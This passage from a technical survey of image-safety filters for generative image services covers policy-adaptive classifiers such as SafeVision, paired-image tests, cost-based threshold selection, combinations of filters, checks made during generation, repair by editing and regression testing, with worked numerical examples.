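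PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own model, so its lead needs confirming elsewhere. They trained it directly on pairs in which one policy blocks a picture and another allows it. If *s*₊ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy and *s*₋ its score under the other, training adds a penalty whenever the gap is smaller than a chosen margin *m*:

$$\text{penalty}=\max\bigl(0,\;m-(s_+-s_-)\bigr)$$

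With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.6, the penalty is 0.6. Removing the penalty term cut the model's F1 from 76.9 to 59.2. A version that reasoned in writing before each verdict and was trained with reinforcement learning scored 64.6. This result goes against the remedy of Piao and colleagues, but the comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning or the reinforcement learning caused the lower score.

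Even PolicyShiftGuard does worse on unfamiliar policies. Its F1 was 86.8 on policies from the same family as its training policies and 67.0 on new ones. People who judged samples of both kinds scored 89.1 on the first kind and 91.1 on the second.

### SafeVision and categories absent from training

Xu and colleagues claim that their filter, SafeVision, adapts to new threats without retraining. They built versions with two and eight billion parameters from a general model, InternVL2.5. For training, they used a classifier to pick out likely unsafe images from the web collection LAION-400M, then kept those that four vision-language models all placed in the same category. They wrote six different questions and answers for each image, because training on a single kind of question tended to make the model worse at understanding pictures and following policies.

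The team then repeated a cycle of training the model, examining its mistakes, updating the written policy and removing images with doubtful labels. SafeVision and three outside models voted on which images to keep. In round *n*, SafeVision's vote had a weight of *w*√*n*, and the other three models shared the rest equally. With a *w* of 0.25, for example, SafeVision's vote would count for a quarter of the total in the first round and half in the fourth. Increasing its weight can help remove bad labels as the model improves, but it can also remove correctly labeled images that are hard for the model to classify. In the last stage, the team gave extra weight to the words that state the verdict and trained the model on corrected versions of its earlier mistakes.

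On the two test sets that Xu and colleagues assembled, the larger SafeVision model was 92.0% and 91.3% accurate, compared with 83.4% and 75.8% for GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench, which other researchers made, SafeVision led by only 71.4% to 70.3%. These accuracy figures don't give precision or recall.

The team tested adaptation on eight categories that they say are absent from SafeVision's data: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. Each filter received a written policy and four examples described in words. SafeVision did about as well as GPT-4o and the general model InternVL2.5-26B, and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3. The team charts these results as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall but, like AUC, does not give precision or recall at a particular threshold.

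Several of the eight categories weren't really new, because blood, fire, guns and cocaine overlap with SafeVision's training categories, which included violence, disasters and emergencies, and "weapons and substance abuse". Gambling and cults are more convincing tests. The smaller SafeVision model did poorly however the team wrote the examples, because it tended to fall back on the categories it was trained on. The claim of adaptation therefore applies only to the larger model, which itself got worse when the team gave it many more than four examples.

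LlavaGuard's score of zero on weapon pictures is also doubtful evidence. Weapons are one of its nine categories, although Xu and colleagues attribute the score to an unseen category. They read the verdicts by searching each answer for keywords, so an unexpected answer format could have produced the zero. A rule that allows some pictures of weapons could also have produced it.

SafeVision took 65 milliseconds per image when it returned only a label and 313 when it also returned an explanation, which is why the paper gives two speeds, under 100 milliseconds and about 300. GPT-4o took about five seconds per image. SafeVision would take about 11 minutes to label 10,000 images, or about 52 minutes with explanations. A long policy with examples may slow SafeVision down, as Bluesky's policy slowed Gemma 4.

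SafeVision's results are compatible with those from SafeEditBench, because the two tests differ. Xu and colleagues' test adds prohibitions, and a filter that tends to block suspicious pictures can do well on it. SafeEditBench also includes permissive policies, under which a filter has to allow pictures that it was trained to block. Piao and colleagues didn't test SafeVision, and Song and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop it, don't include it in their main results. It is reasonable for an operator to try SafeVision for a new prohibition, but not to assume that it will stop blocking something when the policy changes to allow it.

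### When only the unsafe detail changes

A filter can also misjudge an image under a clear, familiar policy because it misses the detail that matters. Helbling and colleagues tested this with 1,510 pairs of images. They made the pairs by taking unsafe images from LlavaGuard's dataset and removing only the unsafe detail, such as an insulting gesture or a symbol, with an image editor. About 72% of the edits failed an automatic check, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by eye.

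They gave eight general models the relevant policy and compared the results with those on a balanced sample of ordinary LlavaGuard images. The table shows the results for four of these models. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, which is possible because half of the images in each set are unsafe.

| Model | Precision, ordinary | Precision, pairs | Recall, ordinary | Recall, pairs | False positive rate, pairs |
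|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 78.3% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 64.2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 80.6% | 77.9% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 75.0% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 13% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 82.8% | 80.8% | 31.6% | 20.9% | 5% |

Recall fell for all eight models, while precision fell for six and rose slightly or moderately for two. The most common error by far was calling both pictures in a pair safe, which misses the unsafe one. Calling both unsafe was less common, and swapping the two labels was rare.

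The lower recall more likely comes from how the images were selected. The set includes only images that a small edit made safe, so it favours pictures whose unsafe part is small or subtle. The editing itself can't explain the lower recall, because the unsafe half of each pair is the original image.

A different threshold wouldn't solve the problem, since the four models for which Helbling and colleagues plotted results across all thresholds did worse on the pairs overall. The image encoder seems to be partly responsible. The team compared the CLIP embeddings that LLaVA 1.5 uses for the two pictures in each pair, and the model made more mistakes when the embeddings were more similar. If a picture with a knife and one without it have nearly the same embeddings, the language model has little information to tell them apart, however well written the rule is. An operator can check for this by asking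 the model whether there is a knife in the picture, without giving it a policy. If it answers wrongly, the operator needs a different model or a closer crop, and rewriting the policy is unlikely to help.

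## Combining checks and choosing an operating point

Rewriting the policy never removes all of a filter's errors, so an operator has to decide which errors to accept. With a single filter, the operator does this by choosing a threshold, which sets the recall and the false positive rate. That pair of rates is the filter's *operating point*.

### What each error costs

Let *C*ₘ be the cost of showing an unsafe image and *C*ᵦ the cost of blocking a safe one. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the expected cost per generated image is:

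$$K=b(1-r)\,C_m+(1-b)\,f\,C_\beta$$

The harms of a missed image and a wrongful block affect the best threshold only through their ratio. An operator can therefore weigh the two errors by estimating how many wrongful blocks would be as bad as one missed image.

In this invented example, a children's drawing service and an art platform use the same filter, and 1% of the images on each are unsafe. The children's service considers a miss 200 times as bad as a wrongful block, and the art platform considers it 5 times as bad. The table gives results for 10,000 images.

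| Threshold | Unsafe images missed | Safe images blocked | Cost to children's service | Cost to art platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 2 | 1,980 | 2,380 | 1,990 |
| 0.19 | 5 | 990 | **1,990** | 1,015 |
| 0.20 | 9 | 495 | 2,295 | 540 |
| 0.21 | 25 | 99 | 5,099 | **224** |
| 0.22 | 54 | 10 | 10,810 | 280 |

The children's service does best at a setting of 0.19 and the art platform at 0.21. At those settings, the children's service misses a fifth as many unsafe images as the art platform but blocks ten times as many safe ones.

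A rough ratio is enough to choose a threshold, though few operators could defend a figure as exact as 200. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.19 stops 4 more unsafe images and blocks 495 more safe ones, or about 124 for each unsafe image stopped. Lowering it again to 0.18 blocks 330 more safe images for each additional unsafe one stopped. So 0.19 is the best of these thresholds for any ratio between about 124 and 330, and 0.21 is the best for any ratio between about 3 and 25. A team that can't agree on how bad a miss is may still agree on whether it would block 100 harmless drawings to stop one gory one.

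The best threshold depends as much on the base rate as on the weight given to each kind of error. If only 0.1% of images were unsafe, the children's service would do best with a threshold of 0.21, because the filter would wrongly block about ten times as many safe images as before for each unsafe one it stopped. If that threshold seems too lax, the service has probably given misses too little weight. It could also limit the share of unsafe images it misses and use the highest threshold that meets that limit.

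A real art platform couldn't use false positive rates measured on another service for this table, because its safe images include painted nudes, which classifiers block more often than ordinary pictures. A single average also hides differences between groups. The LAION classifier, for example, blocked pictures of women far more often than pictures of men.

### Blocking on either filter or on both

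An operator with two filters can block an image when either one flags it, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. Blocking only when both flag it lowers both. If filters A and B have recalls *r*_A and *r*_B, and both flag a share *r*_both of unsafe images, then:

$$r_{\text{either}}=r_A+r_B-r_{\text{both}}$$

The same formula works for false positive rates. If the filters' errors are independent, *r*_both is *r*_A × *r*_B. Otherwise, the operator has to measure *r*_both by running both filters on the same images.

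Suppose filter A has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%, and filter B has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 2%. In the correlated case, 65% of unsafe images and 1.5% of safe ones trigger both filters. Precision is calculated assuming that 1% of images are unsafe.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 3% | 21% |
| B alone | 70% | 2% | 26% |
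| Either, independent errors | 94% | 4.9% | 16% |
| Either, correlated errors | 85% | 3.5% | 20% |
| Both, independent errors | 56% | 0.06% | 90% |
| Both, correlated errors | 65% | 1.5% | 30% |

Correlated errors do the most damage to the rule that blocks an image only when both filters flag it. An operator who multiplied the published error rates would expect nine in ten blocks to be correct, but only three in ten would be. Under the rule that blocks an image when either filter flags it, correlation means that B catches fewer of the unsafe images A misses. B catches 70% of all unsafe images, but only a quarter of those A misses in the correlated case. Whether B is worth running alongside A depends on the second figure.

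Filters that share an image encoder tend to make the same errors, because a detail that CLIP barely encodes is hard for every filter built on it to detect. Shared training data can also cause shared errors, because two networks can learn the same wrong label. Filters from different developers may overlap much less. This was true of the four that Friedrich and colleagues ran on web photographs.

The common pairing of Q16 with NudeNet blocks an image if either filter flags it. Qu and colleagues tested this pairing in 2024 and measured a combined F1 of 0.665. Q16 uses CLIP, while NudeNet uses Xception, an unrelated image network, so the two should be less likely to make the same mistakes. But they mostly detect different things, so requiring both to flag an image would block very little.

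NudeNet is a weak choice for detecting sexual content. Its F1 on all the sexual images in UnsafeBench was 0.624, compared with 0.785 for the safety checker. Replacing it with the safety checker might improve detection, though both checks in the pair would then depend on CLIP.

### What each stage adds

A prompt check saves computation but doesn't examine the picture, which is a particular problem for services that edit uploaded images. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested editors from Google and OpenAI, which blocked 87.1% and 81.6% of edits with an unsafe purpose, respectively. They blocked only 24.2% and 22.4% when the uploaded picture was unsafe but the request was neutral, such as improving its quality. They also blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of harmless edits to safe pictures on sensitive themes. An image check could address the failures on unsafe pictures, which a prompt check misses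 because the requests are neutral.

Prompt checks can also stop requests that would have produced harmless pictures. In tests of the system described in *InGuard*, the prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of the requests whose pictures were safe. The test prompts leaned heavily towards risky subjects, so the share would be much lower in ordinary traffic. The system blocks only the most severe of the flagged requests. It alters the embeddings of the rest to steer the picture away from unsafe content, then checks the half-finished image.

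#### Accuracy during generation

Without safeguards, between 43% and 56% of the test pictures were unsafe, depending on the generator. With the full system, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely, counting blocked requests as safe. Assuming the safeguards made no safe picture unsafe, they prevented about 96% to 98% of the unsafe ones. A conventional combination of a prompt classifier and an output filter did almost as well, at 97.0% to 98.8%.

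The two arrangements differed more in their effect on harmless requests. The conventional one blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of them, while the system working inside the generator blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5%. If 1% of requests were harmful, about 18% to 27% of the internal system's interventions would be on harmful requests.

Two features of the test make this advantage less certain. The harmless group left out requests whose prompt was rated risky but whose picture was safe, which overcautious prompt checks are most likely to block. The two arrangements also used different blocking thresholds, so stricter settings in the conventional one may explain some of the difference. The differences in safety are too small to interpret given the possible errors in the labels, which came from a vision-language model. A manual audit found the labels more than 98% accurate, but an error rate near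 2% would be as large as the share of unsafe pictures that remained.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compared prompt checks directly with checks during generation. Their own method uses a calculation that many generators already make. At each step, the generator processes the unfinished picture once with the prompt and once without it. If *H*ₚ and *H*₀ are the resulting values in one internal layer, the difference *D* shows what the prompt is contributing:

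$$D=H_p-H_0$$

The method summarises *D* at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and a linear classifier then decides whether to stop generation. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 92% to 96% of risky prompts on five generators, averaged over nudity and violence. Three prompt checks caught between 25% and 43%.

Li and colleagues set each method's threshold using the same 300 harmless prompts on which they measured the 5% rate, so the rate on new prompts could differ. They also count stopping a risky prompt as correct even if its image would have been safe, so their results don't measure recall on unsafe images. Their comparison doesn't include an output filter.

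An operator can't get the same benefit by running an ordinary output filter earlier, because a filter for this stage needs training on unfinished images. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested existing filters on rough reconstructions of pictures at step 20 of 50. The widely used classifier Falconsai flagged every picture, while LlavaGuard flagged none from two of the generators.

#### Speed

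The *InGuard* figure of 50% to 55.6% is the share of steps skipped, so it doesn't account for the time the checks take. Li and colleagues measured time and found that stopping after 15 of 50 steps, which skips 70% of them, saved between 61% and 72% of the time. With the generator Z-Image, for example, it cut the wait from 62 seconds to 23.

Operators save this time only on requests they stop. If 1% of requests are unsafe, and a check catches 94.5% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, it stops about 6% of all requests and saves about 4% of the total generating time. More than four fifths of that saving comes from stopping harmless requests. Early checks save a worthwhile amount of computing only when a large share of requests are unsafe.

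#### New categories and new generators

The tests in *InGuard* covered pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, such as Elsa and SpongeBob, but not hate, privacy or any category absent from training. The classifiers have a fixed set of outputs, so adding a sixth character would require retraining them. The method from Li and colleagues looks easier to extend, because it needs only 144 examples of each new concept and 256 harmless ones. But they tested it only on nudity and violence, and an operator has to train a separate detector for each generator.

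Yang and colleagues tried to avoid that last requirement by converting each generator's unfinished pictures into a common format, so that one detector could work for all of them. The detector's F1 was 0.86 to 0.90 on the five generators used in training and 0.74 to 0.88 on four others. Recall was at least 88% on all five training generators but fell to about 65% on two of the new ones, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

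An output filter needs no access to the generator, so an operator can switch generators without rebuilding the filter. It also examines details that are still unclear halfway through generation. When there is an earlier check, the output filter helps only by catching unsafe images that the earlier check missed, and its recall on those images may be well below its published recall.

### Repairing a picture instead of blocking it

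A system can also edit a flagged image instead of blocking it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, trained a model that receives the prompt and the generated image, writes an assessment, and either accepts the image or produces an edited version. It then assesses its own edit and can try again. To create the training data, GPT-4o assessed each image and rewrote the prompt, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the replacement.

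SafeEditor sharply reduced outright refusals. On three sets of prompts, its false positive rate was between 0% and 0.35%, compared with 10% to 17% for LlavaGuard and 31% to 38% for another output filter, ImageGuard. However, a safe picture counted as a false positive only if SafeEditor still hadn't accepted it after three rounds of editing. If SafeEditor changed a safe picture needlessly and then accepted it, that counted as a success.

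Such changes can matter. In one of the team's successful examples, the request was for a realistic image of a mouth full of bacteria, and SafeEditor made the image abstract. A dentist who needed it for a talk would consider that an error. The policy behind the training data also prohibits nudity regardless of artistic intent, so the art platform in the earlier example would need a different version.

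SafeEditor raised the share of safe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 85.3% to 94.4%, which cut the unsafe share by about 62%. GPT-4o judged these results and also supplied the training judgments, which may favour SafeEditor. Pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before, with the score falling from 33.6 to 32.6. With PromptGuard, which works on the prompt, 96.9% of pictures were safe, but the prompt-match score fell to 25.1. After several rounds of editing, SafeEditor sometimes became overcautious and image quality dropped.

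*InGuard* uses another form of repair, changing the embeddings, which turned between 30% and 68% of the flagged unsafe pictures into safe ones. Both results suggest that a repaired picture needs checking again before the user sees it.

Repair can also change the best threshold. If the children's service had a reliable editor, and its users minded a needless edit half as much as a needless block, missing an unsafe picture would be 400 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 200. The best threshold in the table would then fall from 0.19 to 0.18. The service would also have to pay for the extra pictures, since each round of editing produces another one.

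### Passing doubtful cases to a slower check

A fast filter is usually right about images that score far from the threshold, so an operator can set two thresholds, show everything below the lower one, block everything above the upper one, and send the images in between to a slower, more accurate model.

With the filter from the first table and thresholds of 0.19 and 0.22, 10,000 images divide as follows.

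| Score | Unsafe images | Safe images | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.19 | 5 | 8,910 | show |
| 0.19 to 0.22 | 49 | 980 | send to slower model |
| Above 0.22 | 46 | 10 | block |

Suppose the slower model catches 80% of the unsafe images it receives and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones. The whole system would then miss about 15 unsafe images and block 59 safe ones. For the art platform, both numbers are lower than with its best single threshold, which missed 25 unsafe images and blocked 99 safe ones.

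The children's service would be worse off under this arrangement. It would block 931 fewer safe images but miss about 10 more unsafe ones, and it counts each miss as equal to 200 wrongful blocks. The slower model would need a recall above about 90% on the doubtful images for the change to benefit the service. Those images are harder than average, so the operator has to measure recall on them specifically. A slower model that uses the same image encoder as the fast filter may also give uncertain results for the same images.

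The slower model handles only about a tenth of the images. At the rates Qu and colleagues reported for GPT-4V in 2024, checking 1,029 images would cost about $21 and take 51 minutes, while checking all 10,000 would cost $200 and take more than eight hours. Newer policy-reading filters can be much faster.

People can review the cases that the slower model can't settle, but rarely while a user is waiting for a picture. Human review works better where a delay is acceptable, such as before a picture appears in a public gallery or after a user appeals. The operator should keep the number of cases small because the work exposes reviewers to disturbing images. Qu and colleagues labelled all their images themselves, partly to spare other people that exposure.

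### Keeping the checks accurate

A filter's error rates can change whenever someone updates its model, policy text, thresholds or surrounding software. A *regression test* reruns the filter on a fixed set of images with agreed verdicts after every such change. The set should include confirmed past failures. The operator should compare verdicts image by image, because an update that fixes 30 mistakes and introduces 30 others leaves the total unchanged, even if all the new mistakes are in one category.

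Regression tests contain only known problems, so reviewers also need to look at samples of the images that the filter passes. They find mistakes much faster among images that score just below the threshold than in a purely random sample. At the art platform's threshold of 0.21, about one in 46 passed images that score above 0.19 is unsafe, compared with about one in 395 of all passed images. Reviewers still need some random images from lower scores, because a filter with no concept for gore may give a gory picture a very low score.

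Appeals help the operator find wrongful blocks. Many blocked users will try another prompt instead of appealing, so the operator can't calculate the false positive rate from appeals, but it can look for categories or groups of people in which reviewers overturn an unusual number of decisions. Users who receive an unsafe picture need a separate way to report it. The named contact that Rando and colleagues recommend serves this purpose, and the operator can add the image from each confirmed report to the regression test.

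When the generator changes, the operator has to test more than the fixed images, even if the filter stays the same. Those images show whether the filter still works as before, but not how it handles the new generator's pictures. The operator therefore also has to run a fixed set of prompts through the new generator and label the results. In *InGuard*, ordinary image classifiers with the same design and training procedure had an average F1 of 93.8 on pictures from Qwen-Image and 88.0 on those from FLUX.2 [klein]. Part of the gap is probably because a smaller share of the FLUX.2 pictures were unsafe, which lowers F1 by itself.

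The threshold may need to move too. Li and colleagues set theirs with scores from *n* safe requests that they had not used for training. For a new request with score *s*, they calculate:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of safe scores}\ge s}{n+1}$$

The filter stops the request if *p* is at or below a chosen limit. With 200 safe requests and a limit of 7.5%, it stops the request only if at most 14 of the safe scores are at least as high as the request's score. The expected false positive rate is then no more than 7.5%, provided that future safe requests resemble the 200. In the reported tests, it averaged 4.2%. The guarantee doesn't apply to a new generator, whose scores may be generally higher or lower, so the operator has to collect new safe scores before releasing the generator.
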